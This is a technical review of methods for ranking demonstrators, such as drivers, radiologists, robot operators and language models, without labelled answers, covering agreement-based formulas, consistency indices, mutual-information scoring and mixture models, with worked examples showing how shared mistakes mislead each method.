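The test with four demonstrators compares drivers with one another, so it can't detect a mistake that the whole pool shares. Suppose drivers in the town customarily speed up when a light turns amber, and have similar customs for other states. Each driver follows these customs in some states and departs from them independently of the others. Every product of pairs then matches, and the formula returns each driver's rate of following the customs as though it were their accuracy.

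| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy according to the formula | 90% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| True accuracy if the convention is right in 80% of states | 74% | 68% | 56% | 62% |
| True accuracy if it is right in 50% of states | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| True accuracy if it is right in 20% of states | 26% | 32% | 44% | 38% |

If the convention is usually right, the formula overstates everyone's accuracy but keeps them in the correct order. If the convention is usually wrong, the formula reverses the order. The sign rules don't help in that case because they only show that most drivers follow the convention.

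The table assumes that drivers depart from the convention at random, but a skilled driver would depart from it when it is wrong. Suppose a perfect driver joins the pool in the town where the convention is right in 80% of states. This driver follows it in exactly those states, so the formula gives an accuracy of 80%. Driver A appears better at 90%, but is right only 74% of the time. The pool still passes the test because the perfect driver's departures are unrelated to anyone else's.

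### Hard states and specialists

Demonstrators can make correlated mistakes without learning from one another. If some states are harder than others, everyone errs more often in the hard ones, so a mistake by A is evidence that B erred too.

Suppose A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time in the easy half of the states, and 58%, 56% and 52% of the time in the hard half. Their overall accuracies are 74%, 68% and 56%, but the formula gives 79%, 72% and 57%. It overstates each reliability by the same factor of 1.2, so it still ranks them correctly. The four-demonstrator test doesn't reveal the error, because a common factor affects all the products equally. In general, the ranking is correct if difficulty reduces everyone's reliability in the same proportion.

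That proportion does not hold when demonstrators specialise. Suppose A is right 95% of the time on motorways and 65% in town, while B and C are right 65% of the time on motorways and 95% in town. If half the states are of each kind, all three have an overall accuracy of 80%. The formula gives A 70% and B and C 84%, because B and C are both better in town and worse on motorways. If the analyst can tell motorway states from town states, applying the formula to each kind separately gives the correct accuracies.

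The kind of situation may also be hidden. For example, the right action at a light may be clearly to brake, clearly to drive on, or hard to judge, with nothing in the recordings to show which. Allman and colleagues discuss a model with three hidden kinds, in which four people each choose between two options. Many values of its 14 unknowns fit the same data, even though there are 15 free frequencies. Their theorem shows that five people are enough to determine the unknowns for almost all values. The analyst then learns how each driver behaves in each hidden kind, but still has to decide which behaviour is right in each.

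### Methods that allow shared sources

Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, assume that demonstrators err independently only if they are in different groups. Members of a group follow a hidden source, such as an instructor, but depart from it independently of one another.

To find the groups, Jaffe and colleagues apply the comparison of products to many sets of four classifiers. For each pair of classifiers, they add up how far the products disagree across all sets containing that pair. Pairs with high totals probably share a source, and a clustering algorithm uses the totals to sort the classifiers into groups. The analyst then applies the original model twice, first to get each member's reliability relative to its group's source, and then to get each source's reliability relative to the truth. Multiplying the two gives the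 member's own reliability.

The second stage needs at least three groups with informative sources, for the same reason that the original formula needs three demonstrators. In the example with five drivers, the analyst would find only two groups, one with A, D and E and the other with B and C, and couldn't tell from the agreement between the two sources which is more accurate. Jaffe and colleagues note that a set of four also passes the test when three or more of its members share a source, so the test can't distinguish a pool that follows one convention from a pool without any shared source.

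They also prove that pairs within a group score higher than pairs from different groups, under conditions that include equal group sizes and classifiers that all beat chance by some margin. The proof helps only for large pools. With ten groups of classifiers that are each right 80% of the time, it requires members of a group to make almost identical mistakes. With three groups or fewer, it guarantees nothing. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work without them.

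Jaffe and colleagues simulated 20 classifiers labeling 10,000 items. One group of classifiers shared a source, and the rest were independent. When the group had six or fewer classifiers, their method's combined answers were about as accurate as those of a method given the true structure. Beyond six, their method increasingly failed to identify the group.

They also tested it on three data sets from a competition to detect cancer mutations, each with about 100 classifiers and more than 100,000 items. On one of them, they compared their method's scores with the dependence calculated from the true answers, and high scores reliably marked dependent pairs. On the third data set, their method's combined answers had a balanced error of 1.8%, compared with 2.3% for the method that assumes independence and 4.3% for majority voting. On the second, their method beat both again, with 2.3%, but the best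 single classifier had 1.8%. These are errors in the combined answers, so they don't show whether the method ranked the classifiers correctly.

Jaffe and colleagues compared two ways of choosing five classifiers to vote. In one, they took the most accurate classifier from each group and kept the best five of those. In the other, they took the five that looked most accurate under the assumption of independence. Choosing from separate groups gave a lower error on all three data sets, including 2.8% versus 4.1% on the second data set. A company that wants several good drivers to copy could likewise avoid choosing five pupils of the same instructor.

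*Ranking and Combining Latent Structured Predictive Scores without Labeled Data* (Afshar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to classifiers that give scores instead of yes-or-no answers. For drivers, the score might be how hard they press the brake, treated as a sign of whether braking is right. The method assumes that each score equals its source's score times a constant, plus random noise, and that each source's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for each true answer. It estimates the number of sources from the covariance table, which works if the sources vary more than the noise does.

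This model still requires the sources to be independent given the truth. If two instructors trained at the same school and passed on the same bad habit, their pupils share mistakes across groups, and neither method accounts for that.

### More than two actions

With more than two actions, two drivers can both be wrong and still disagree. If there are k actions and mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones, the formula needs only a new scale. Both r and c become

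(k × rate − 1) / (k − 1)

where the rate is accuracy for r and agreement for c. With four actions and accuracies of 90% and 80%, the drivers agree in 72.7% of states. This gives c = 0.636, which equals the product of their reliabilities, 0.867 and 0.733. On this scale, r is the same as the expertise parameter of Beliaev and colleagues, if the optimal policy always takes a single action.

Mistakes are seldom spread evenly across the wrong actions, though. Suppose three drivers err independently and are each right 60% of the time, but always choose the same wrong action when they err. Each pair agrees in 52% of states, and the formula estimates each driver's accuracy at 70%. An analyst can avoid this error by estimating a full table for each driver, showing how often the driver takes each action when each action is right. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger prove that statistics on single classifiers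 and pairs, which their method uses, can't in general determine all the entries of these tables. Combinations of three drivers' choices can, and by the theorem of Allman and colleagues, three drivers are enough for any number of actions, for almost all values of the tables.

More actions also mean more possible relabelings. With two actions, the analyst has to rule out one reversal, but with four there are 24 ways to match the hidden answers to the actions. The analyst can single out one of them by assuming that drivers usually take the right action in each kind of state.

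All these versions assume one right action per state. When two roads are equally good, drivers' skill estimates still go up if they happen to prefer the same one and down if they don't.

### Continuous actions

Two drivers never have exactly the same steering angle or lane position, so their agreement has to be measured by how close their values are. In *Unsupervised Ensemble Regression*, Dror, Nadler and colleagues (2017) assume that each expert's answer equals the best possible answer plus a deviation, and that different experts' deviations are uncorrelated.

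Suppose A, B and C typically stray 10, 20 and 40 centimetres from the ideal line through a bend. The average squared distance between two drivers is then the sum of their squared deviations, which is 500 for A and B, 1,700 for A and C, and 2,000 for B and C. Adding the two figures that involve A, subtracting the third and halving gives 100, the square of A's 10 centimetres.

Shared mistakes cause the same failure as before. If B and C both stray 40 centimetres but cut the same corners, so that their deviations have a correlation of 0.9, the calculation gives estimates of 39 centimetres for A and 13 centimetres each for B and C.

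Dror and colleagues also require the analyst to know the average and the variance of the right answers. If every driver keeps 20 centimetres too far to the left, their distances from one another don't change, so only someone who knows the correct average position can detect the error.

The data also don't determine how well the best possible driver could do. If the recordings omit ice on the road, even the best answer based on the recorded state is sometimes wrong. Dror and colleagues show that the data are consistent with any size for this unavoidable error between zero and the full variance of the right answers. Its size doesn't affect the ranking, because it adds the same amount to every driver's average squared error. They estimate it with a further rule, and they report that their method reliably picked out the most and least accurate experts in their experiments.

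### Mistakes that lead to further mistakes

The running example assumes that no choice affects the next state. In real driving, a mistake can last many seconds, so sampling once a second counts it many times. If each decision lasts ten seconds, 1,000 recorded moments contain only 100 decisions, and the chance error in A's estimated accuracy rises from about 5 points to about 15.

A mistake can also change which action is right. If driver A misses an exit, A should turn round while driver B should carry on. An analyst who compares the two at the same moment will count one missed exit as a long series of disagreements. Comparing them only in states they share avoids this but leaves out everything that follows from the mistake. One compromise is to count only the first decision on which two drivers differ in each trip, so each trip adds at most one disagreement per pair.

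Dependence over time can sometimes be useful. *Unsupervised Ensemble Classification with Sequential and Networked Data* (2019) extends the model to items that depend on one another in a sequence or through a network. Allman and colleagues prove a related result for a single series of observations with two possible outcomes. When a hidden condition has two possible values and changes gradually, three consecutive observations are enough to identify the model for almost all parameter values.

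A single driver's recordings could therefore reveal their accuracy. Suppose one of two lanes is always faster, and the faster lane stays the same from one recorded moment to the next 90% of the time. A driver who picks the faster lane 80% of the time, with independent errors, repeats their choice from one moment earlier in 64.4% of cases and from two moments earlier in 61.5%. On the scale from −1 to 1, these rates are 0.288 and 0.230. Squaring the first, dividing by the second and taking the square root gives 0.6, which is the driver's reliability.

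The calculation fails if mistakes persist. Suppose the driver is right 80% of the time overall, but errs 60% of the time immediately after a mistake and only 10% of the time after a right choice. The driver repeats choices more often, so the same calculation gives an accuracy of 97%. Comparing this driver with others who err independently would still give 80%, because whether the driver stays in the wrong lane doesn't depend on whether the others are in it.

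## Test whether agreement and consistency track skill

The agreement formula requires demonstrators to err fully independently, which real ones rarely do. An analyst can instead use agreement only to rank them. The idea is that good performers behave alike because they all find the right action, while poor performers go wrong in different ways. This can hold only if there is one good way to act and the typical demonstrator does better than chance. Good performers should also be consistent, choosing the same action whenever the same situation recurs. Researchers have tested both ideas on data where the right answers or the better performers are known.

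### Agreement with other people

Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, define a person's *decision similarity* as their average percentage agreement with each other member of the pool. When there are two possible answers and errors are independent, the expected difference in similarity between persons j and i is

E(S_j) − E(S_i) = (p_j − p_i) × (N − 2)/(N − 1) × (2p̄ − 1)

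where p_j and p_i are their accuracies, N is the number of people and p̄ is the average accuracy of everyone else. If everyone else is right more than half the time on average, the last factor is positive, and the more accurate person has the higher similarity.

In the running example, average agreement with the others is 66% for A, 65% for B and 57% for C, which ranks them correctly. But A leads B by only one point, although A is right ten points more often. Their agreement with each other counts equally for both, so the gap depends only on how often each agrees with C, and C is barely better than a guesser. With 1,000 states, B would score higher than A by chance about one time in nine.

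Kurvers and colleagues also ran simulations without assuming that people decide independently. They drew groups of ten people from many distributions of accuracy, gave them 10, 25 or 100 cases, and varied how strongly their decisions were correlated. Whenever average accuracy was above chance, more accurate people had higher similarity, except in the most extreme scenario, with few cases and the strongest correlation. The simulations assumed that correlations are about the same throughout the group, and Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship can fail when some subgroups are more correlated than others, as with B and C when they shared an instructor.

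They then used four sets of real decisions with known right answers. The table gives the rank correlation between similarity and accuracy, which is 1 if people rank in the same order on both and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Task | People | Cases | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding breast cancer in mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Finding skin cancer in images | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
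| Forecasting geopolitical events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Saying which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

The people with the highest similarity on some of the cases did substantially better than average on the others, even when they were selected using only a few cases. The most accurate people resembled one another, while the least accurate did not, as the idea of convergence predicts.

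Average accuracy was well above chance in all four data sets. Kurvers and colleagues separated the "kind" cases, which most people got right, from the "wicked" ones, which most people got wrong. People with high similarity were more accurate on the kind cases but not on the wicked ones. The good results therefore come from pools where most people were usually right, and an analyst with unlabeled recordings can't check whether the same is true of the drivers.

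The proportion of kind cases limits how far a person's rate of agreement with the majority can differ from their accuracy. The two can differ by at most five points if the majority is right in 95% of cases, but by as much as 40 points if it is right in only 60%.

Anthropologists face the same problem when local people answer a question differently and no outsider knows who is correct. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, use how often each pair of informants agrees to estimate each informant's *competence*, the probability of knowing an answer without guessing. They assume that all informants share one set of correct answers, that they answer independently, and that each is equally competent on every question.

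Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students in a university's student union, using 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions with known answers. The competence estimated from agreement correlated at 0.93 with the competence calculated from the answer key. The estimates were slightly too high, averaging 0.54 against 0.49 from the key. The method also inferred the right answer to 39 of the questions. It got one wrong, whether the star of *Spartacus* had the surname Burton, because most students wrongly said yes. The probabilities it gave to the answers were so close to 0 or 1 that they provided no useful warning of the error.

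Romney and colleagues check their assumptions by testing whether a single factor, competence, accounts for the pattern of agreement. In the student data, the first factor was more than five times as large as the second. Like the test with four demonstrators, this check can't detect a wrong convention that the whole pool shares.

They also cite a study by Boster of the Aguaruna people's names for varieties of manioc, a root crop. Boster led people through gardens, asked them to name the plants, and later asked again. Those who agreed most with others also agreed most with their own earlier answers. He took this as evidence that agreement shows knowledge. The inference is safer for names than for driving, because a plant's correct name is whatever knowledgeable speakers call it, while most drivers in a town may share a bad habit, such as speeding up at an amber light.

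In *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks*, Lee, Steyvers and colleagues (2012) applied the idea to rankings, which contain more information than yes-or-no answers. They asked 70 students to order lists, such as American holidays by date or countries by area. One ordering of ten items settles 45 pairwise comparisons, so a single answer per person can be informative. Their model gives each item a position on a shared line. It assumes that each person perceives these positions with random error, and it infers the size of that error from the answers alone, with a smaller error indicating more expertise.

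The correlation between each person's inferred error and their actual mistakes was between 0.78 and 0.95 on five of the six general-knowledge lists, and 0.56 on the sixth, the populations of world cities. When the students made predictions, the correlation was 0.72 for the final order of 32 American football teams and 0.40 for the order of elimination in a television contest. The students' own ratings of their expertise were less closely related to their mistakes, with correlations no stronger than 0.31 before the task and 0.61 after it.

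Lee and colleagues warn that their measure compares people without giving their absolute skill level, because the same inferred error corresponded to different numbers of mistakes on different lists. They also expect the measure to fail if most people share a mistaken belief or if several answers are justified.

Asking people how sure they are doesn't remove the problem of shared mistakes. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired people after they had answered and took the more confident member's answer on each trial. These answers were usually more accurate than those of the better member of the pair. They were less accurate when most participants were wrong, because people were more confident in the popular answer even when it was false. An analyst who treats a driver's quick, unhesitating choices as a sign of skill may make the same mistake.

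### Agreement with oneself

A driver may have faced the same state more than once, even if no other driver faced it. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, argue that an expert must respond differently to different situations and similarly to similar ones. They combine these requirements in a ratio, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, which usually divides how much a person's average response varies between situations by how much their responses vary when the same situation is repeated.

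Suppose four drivers each take three bends twice. The table gives their speeds in kilometres per hour.

| | Gentle bend | Medium bend | Sharp bend | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60, 62 | 49, 51 | 38, 40 | 121 |
| Ben | 55, 65 | 45, 55 | 35, 45 | 4 |
| Cara | 49, 51 | 49, 51 | 49, 51 | 0 |
| Dev | 38, 40 | 49, 51 | 60, 62 | 121 |

Ben slows down for sharp bends as much as Anna does but is erratic, so his index is much lower. Cara drives steadily but ignores the road, so her index is zero. Dev speeds up as the bends get sharper, and his index equals Anna's. The index depends only on how regularly behaviour follows the situation, so it can't distinguish a good rule from its opposite.

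Larrick and Feiler make a similar point in *Expertise in Decision Making* with an astrologer who consistently predicts human behaviour from the stars, although the predictions are unrelated to what happens. A driver who always slows down for red cars and never for blue ones would also get a high index. So although skilled demonstrators are usually consistent, consistency alone doesn't show that a demonstrator is skilled.

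In tests on tasks with known right answers, the index tracked skill moderately well. Twelve experienced golfers putted at a taped cross from nine starting points, in two rounds of 21 putts. The index used only how far each ball rolled, not how far away the cross was. Its rank correlation with the golfers' accuracy was 0.68. Ranking the golfers by how close they came to the group's average distances did better, with a correlation of 0.89, presumably because the group's average putts were about right. For twenty students doing mental arithmetic against the clock, the index's correlation with accuracy was only 0.46.

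Weiss and Shanteau showed that the index separated experts from non-experts in two studies, but it doesn't always. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. The groups didn't differ significantly on the index, and flight experience was unrelated to it. The index may have missed real differences in skill, but experience is an imperfect measure of skill, and the geography students may have been good at judging weather.

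### Scoring robot demonstrations without labels

The people in these studies answered separate questions, but a demonstrator produces a sequence of actions. Tests on demonstrations are therefore closer to what an analyst needs. Beliaev and colleagues correctly ranked five groups of chess players with known ratings, and robotics has a data set with known skill levels.

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, released the data set as part of a benchmark called Robomimic. Its multi-human part contains recordings of people remotely controlling a simulated robot arm to lift a cube, move a can between bins or fit a nut onto a peg. Six operators each supplied 50 demonstrations of each task, and the data set labels two operators "worse", two "okay" and two "better". An analyst can score the demonstrations without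 using these labels, then check how well the scores match them.

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, did this with a method called DemInf. It scores demonstrations by the *mutual information* between states and actions, which measures how much knowing the state helps one predict the action:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) is the *entropy* of the actions, or how varied they are overall. H(A | S) is how varied they remain once the state is known. Suppose half the lights a driver meets are red and half are green. A driver who always stops at red and goes at green has a mutual information of 1 bit. One who does so 90% of the time has 0.53 bits, and one who never stops has 0 bits. A driver who always stops at green and goes at red also has 1 bit, so mutual information, like the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, can't distinguish consistently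 right behaviour from consistently wrong behaviour. Both measures are high when behaviour varies with the situation and is predictable within it.

DemInf estimates the contribution of each demonstration in three steps:

1. It trains two neural networks to compress each state, and each short run of actions, into a few numbers, so that similar states and similar actions lie close together.
2. For each recorded pair of state and action, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest other pair. It then counts how many recorded states lie within that distance of this state, and how many recorded actions lie within it of this action. The lower the two counts, the higher the score.
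3. It averages the scores over the demonstration.

If other demonstrators took different actions in similar states, the nearest matching pairs are far away, the count of nearby states is high, and the score falls. A demonstration's score therefore depends partly on how well it agrees with the others. An action that demonstrators take in every state also lowers the score, because it reveals little about the state.

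The averaging matters because necessary actions can be hard to predict. In the nut task, the better operators scored lowest while the robot grasped the nut, because the exact moment the gripper closes varies. Removing the lowest-scoring moments would therefore remove the grasps.

Hejna and colleagues removed demonstrations one by one, starting with the lowest-scored, and tracked the average tier of the rest. Given exact object positions, their method matched the tiers at least as well as every alternative on all three tasks, though a method called VIP came close. With camera images, it beat all the alternatives. They report these results as curves, without a correlation to compare with the figures for radiologists or forecasters. They also treat each tier as a single operator, so the results don't show whether the scores could separate two operators within a tier.

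The scores also helped with training. In the can task, a policy trained on the filtered images did over 10% better than one trained on all 300 demonstrations. In the nut task, DemInf was the only scoring method whose filtering improved on using all the demonstrations.

The researchers also tested DemInf on real robots. In one experiment, operators made half of the demonstrations poorly on purpose, by dropping objects, taking long routes or moving jerkily. For loading a dish rack, DemInf's ranking was as good as one based on the true labels. Several simpler methods also did well. VIP, which estimates progress towards the goal, benefited because the bad demonstrations were much longer. Another method looked for demonstrations that a trained policy predicted poorly, and the staged mistakes were probably hard to predict. On recordings from members of the public who had never used the robot, these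 simpler methods often did little better than choosing at random, while DemInf was the most consistent at removing poor demonstrations. Testing a score on deliberate mistakes may therefore overestimate how well it will find natural ones.

Hejna and colleagues describe several ways DemInf can fail. A demonstration in which the robot stands still for a long time can score well because it is very predictable, even though it achieves nothing. They recommend removing pauses and using only demonstrations that complete the task, but an unlabeled pool doesn't show which ones do. If the pool mixes several tasks, the method may keep only the easiest. For drivers, this would favour those who stay on empty roads, so the analyst still has to compare drivers in similar states.

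DemInf is also meant to find data that a policy can learn well from, which isn't the same as finding skilled demonstrators. A mediocre driver who does the same simple thing every time may be easier to copy than an excellent one whose choices depend on things the cameras miss, such as a cyclist hidden behind a van.

### When language models supply the demonstrations

Some demonstrators are now language models, whose errors may be less independent than people's because the models can share training data and design. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Two models that picked evenly and independently among three wrong answers would match a third of the time.

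The study found that errors were correlated, and substantially more so between accurate models and between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Other measures, such as the overall rate of agreement, gave similar results. Part of the effect may arise because better models prefer wrong answers that are nearly right, and because some questions are harder for every model.

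*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) uses a measure that also counts agreement on right answers and accounts for the probability a model gives each option. Both measures correct for the fact that accurate models often agree simply because they are right.

These findings weaken the idea that good performers agree because they are right while poor ones make different mistakes. The more accurate models also agree on wrong answers. Scoring by agreement would then overstate their accuracy, although it might still rank them above weaker models. Shared developers are a bigger threat to the ranking. Two models from one developer that make the same mistakes can look better than a more accurate model from another developer, as B and C looked better than A when they shared an instructor.

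Treating models from the same developer as one group can reduce this problem, but it doesn't help if accurate models from different developers make the same mistakes. The measurements are from 2025, and developers have since replaced the models tested. If models' errors become more alike as accuracy rises, the problem will be larger for newer models.

### The wrong habit and the lone expert

Suppose Ed takes the same wrong road every time he visits certain junctions, while the other drivers usually take the right one. He is consistent, but he rarely agrees with the others. If the recordings contain repeated visits, the analyst can see both facts and identify Ed as unusual, but an expert among poor drivers would look the same.

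The table compares these possibilities for five drivers. All errors are independent, and when there are four roads, a driver who errs is equally likely to take any of the three wrong ones.

| | Ed's agreement with each other driver | The others' agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Two roads: Ed is right 10% of the time, the others 80% | 26% | 68% |
| Two roads: Ed is right 90% of the time, the others 20% | 26% | 68% |
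| Four roads: Ed is right 90% of the time, the others 40% | 38% | 28% |

The analyst can't distinguish the first two rows using the pool alone. In the second, the other drivers do worse than chance, perhaps because a misleading road sign fools most of them. Ranking by agreement would put Ed last in both cases, and ranking by consistency could put him first in both. If the two rankings differ sharply for a driver, that driver is worth investigating, but the rankings don't show whether to copy or exclude them.

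In the third row, the others are right less than half the time but more often than the 25% they would get by guessing, and their mistakes are scattered. They agree with Ed more than with one another, so agreement identifies him as the expert. If the others guessed at random, every pair would agree 25% of the time. Only Ed's consistency would then distinguish him, and a driver who always took the same wrong road would be just as consistent.

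### Two equally good strategies

Suppose ten drivers pass a fork where both roads take twelve minutes. Six always take the ring road and four always take the centre. All are perfectly consistent and equally skilled. A ring-road driver agrees with five of the nine others, or 56%, and a centre driver with three, or 33%. Ranking the drivers by agreement therefore puts the centre drivers lower only because fewer drivers take their route.

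DemInf would penalise both groups, usually the smaller one more, because the state no longer predicts the action. This may be sensible for training, since Hejna and colleagues argue that a policy learns more easily from data with a single strategy, but it is a poor reason to call the centre drivers less skilled.

The pool can reveal this kind of split because drivers at the fork agree completely within each group and never across groups. Six good drivers and four erratic ones would produce a very different pattern. If the same split appears at many forks, drivers from different groups may agree less often than chance would predict. Romney and colleagues regard such below-chance agreement as evidence that people don't share one set of answers, and that the researchers' own method doesn't apply.

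An analyst can't tell from the pool alone whether the two strategies are equally good. Six drivers who brake at an amber light and four who speed up would produce the same six-to-four split. Even if both roads take twelve minutes in the recordings, calling them equal assumes that journey time is what matters. An analyst who doesn't know whether the strategies are equally good can leave out the states where the groups split and compare the drivers in the rest. This comparison is fair to both groups if the strategies are equally good, but it misses the most important difference between them if one is dangerous.

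## Check whether the demonstrators mix the same good and bad behaviour

To measure agreement, the analyst compares what drivers do in the same state. If all drivers mix the same good and bad driving in different proportions, as Pan and colleagues assume, the analyst can instead compare how often each driver produces each state-action pair. That frequency depends on how often the driver reaches the state as well as what they do there.

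### What the mixture fixes

Let g(s, a) be the frequency of a state-action pair in good driving and b(s, a) its frequency in bad driving. The recordings of driver i then have the distribution

ρ_i(s, a) = α_i g(s, a) + (1 − α_i) b(s, a)

where α_i is the driver's *share* of good pairs, which stands in for skill. The analyst can estimate ρ_i from the recordings but doesn't know α_i, g or b.

Suppose the recordings distinguish only three kinds of moment. Good driving is 40% braking at amber lights and 60% cruising. Bad driving is 40% speeding up at amber lights and 60% cruising. Anna drives well 80% of the time, Ben 50% and Cara 20%, which gives these frequencies.

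| | Brakes at amber | Speeds up at amber | Cruises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 32% | 8% | 60% |
| Ben | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Cara | 8% | 32% | 60% |

Other shares fit the table just as well if the analyst redefines good and bad driving. Suppose good driving is 36% braking, 4% speeding up and 60% cruising, and bad driving is 4% braking, 36% speeding up and 60% cruising. Shares of 0.875, 0.5 and 0.125 then reproduce the table exactly. Anna, for example, brakes 0.875 × 36% + 0.125 × 4% = 32% of the time. Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" gives shares of 0.125, 0.5 and 0.875, which make Cara the best driver.

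Ben is halfway between the other two in all these versions. In general, the data determine the relative sizes of the gaps between drivers and their order, except that the order could be reversed. The data also limit each driver's share, because no kind of moment can have a negative frequency. If Anna is at the good end, her share must be between 0.75 and 1, Ben's between 0.375 and 0.625, and Cara's between 0 and 0.25. Even then, a company can't tell from the table whether Anna ever drives badly.

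### How anchors fix the levels

An *anchor* is a state-action pair that only good behaviour, or only bad behaviour, produces. Braking and speeding up at amber lights are anchors in the original version of the example, and they determine the levels. Only good driving produces braking, so Cara's share of good driving must be 1/4 of Anna's, the ratio of their braking rates (8/32). Only bad driving produces speeding up, so Anna's share of bad driving must be 1/4 of Cara's. The only shares of good driving that satisfy both conditions are 0.8 for Anna and 0.2 for Cara.

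The analyst only needs to find the pair that Cara produces least often relative to Anna and the pair that Anna produces least often relative to Cara, without having to know which pairs are anchors. With only one kind of anchor, such as an action that bad drivers never take, the data determine the ratios of the shares but not their scale.

Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) developed the theory behind this calculation in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*. They wanted to distinguish neutrons from gamma rays in a radiation detector, but no source produces a pure sample of either, so each of their two samples contained an unknown proportion of the other particle. An analyst comparing Anna with Cara has the same problem, since neither driver is purely good or purely bad.

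They prove that the solution is unique under two conditions. The two contamination rates must sum to less than one, which rules out swapping good and bad. The two pure distributions must also be *mutually irreducible*, meaning that neither can be written as a mixture that includes the other. Anchors in both directions guarantee mutual irreducibility, and so do pairs whose relative frequency under good and bad driving becomes arbitrarily extreme, as with two bell curves of equal width and different centres.

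The solution they single out makes good and bad driving as different as the data allow, so if real anchors don't exist, the calculation understates the gap between the drivers. In the redefined example, the true shares are 0.875 and 0.125, but the calculation still returns 0.8 and 0.2.

Good driving often has no anchors, because bad drivers also do many things right. Suppose good and bad drivers both steer around the same ideal line, with bell-shaped deviations that are twice as wide for the bad drivers. Large deviations indicate bad driving, but small ones occur in both. The calculation then counts half of the bad steering as good, so a driver who always steers badly gets a share of 0.5. ILEED's uniform noise has the same effect, since random choices are sometimes right.

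Some uses don't require levels. An analyst who knows that Anna is better than Cara can sort moments from most to least typical of good driving by the ratio of their frequency in Anna's driving to their frequency in Cara's. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the pure distributions would give the same order. Keeping the best moments for training therefore requires knowing only which driver is better, although choosing where to cut off the list may require the shares.

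### Testing the mixture

Any two drivers fit the model, because the analyst can call everything Anna does good driving and everything Cara does bad driving, and give them shares of 1 and 0. A test needs a third driver. The model then requires the middle driver's frequencies to all be the same mixture of the outer two drivers' frequencies. The test also needs at least three kinds of moment. With only two, each driver has a single free frequency, and the middle one of three numbers is always a mixture of the other two.

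Ben passes in the table because his rate is halfway between Anna's and Cara's for every kind of moment. Suppose he instead braked 20% of the time, sped up 10% and cruised 70%. His braking rate would still be halfway between theirs, but his rate of speeding up would be eleven-twelfths of the way from Cara's to Anna's. No mixture of Anna and Cara could produce his cruising rate either, since they both cruise 60% of the time.

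The model fails in this way when the drivers have different bad habits. Suppose Anna drives well 95% of the time and tailgates the rest. Ben and Cara each drive well 70% of the time, but the rest of the time Ben speeds up at amber lights and Cara cuts corners. No driver's behaviour is a mixture of the other two drivers' behaviour, so the test correctly rejects the model.

Fitting the model anyway will give a misleading answer, because an explanation that contrasts Ben's habit with everything else makes the recordings more probable than one that contrasts good driving with bad. That explanation gives Anna and Cara the same share, although Cara drives badly six times as often.

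Demonstrators can pass the test even when the shares don't measure skill. Three equally skilled drivers who spend 80%, 50% and 20% of their time on motorways fit the model perfectly, because their driving mixes the same two distributions, motorway driving and town driving, in different shares. The analyst therefore has to make sure that the drivers met similar states before treating the shares as a measure of skill.

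### From guessing the driver to scoring the driving

Real recordings contain too many kinds of moment to tabulate, so a neural network has to learn the frequencies. *Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets via Surrogate Set Classification* (Lu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) shows how to do this when the share of positive items in each set is known. A classifier is trained to predict which set an item came from, which needs no labels beyond the set's name. A formula then converts this prediction into the probability that the item is positive.

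For the three drivers, the sets are their recordings and "positive" means good driving. If each driver supplied the same number of moments, the classifier gives a braking moment a 53% probability of being Anna's, 33% of being Ben's and 13% of being Cara's. The formula also needs a *target share*, the proportion of good moments in the setting where the analyst will use the scores. With a target share of 0.5 and the drivers' true shares, the formula gives braking a score of 1, cruising 0.5 and speeding up 0.

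The analyst can't work out the drivers' shares from the classifier's accuracy. If the analyst enters 0.875, 0.5 and 0.125 instead, the scores become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the classifier predicts who was driving exactly as well. Entering the reversed shares gives scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, again with no loss of accuracy. The analyst can use the classifier to rule out only shares that are too close together. Shares of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, for example, would require a score of 1.25 for braking, but a probability can't exceed 1.

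Lu and colleagues have in mind applications where the shares come from outside the data. For example, the sets might be patients from different regions, with each region's disease rate known from medical reports. No such report exists for a pool of drivers. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) uses estimated shares in the same formula.

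### How LEOS-IL estimates the shares

Pan and colleagues apply this idea to demonstrators in a method called LEOS-IL, which estimates the shares and the scores together. They assume that the recordings contain anchors of both kinds. The method has six steps:

1. Guess a share for each demonstrator at random, between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Train a network to score state-action pairs, using the formula to turn its scores into predictions of who produced each pair.
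3. Label every pair that scores above 0.5 as good, and set each demonstrator's share to the fraction of their pairs with that label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Start again with new guesses if the variance of the estimated shares is below 0.0005.
6. Ask an expert to check the labels of a few pairs. If most are wrong, reverse every label and replace each share with one minus its value.

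The proof that the network learns the right scores assumes that the formula uses the correct shares. No proof covers the procedure that alternates between shares and scores.

Step 3 can also go wrong when many pairs appear in both good and bad driving. In the example, cruising has a score of exactly 0.5, so the method would label it bad. Even if the method started from the true shares, its next estimates would be 0.32, 0.2 and 0.08. It works best when nearly every pair clearly belongs to either the good or the bad distribution.

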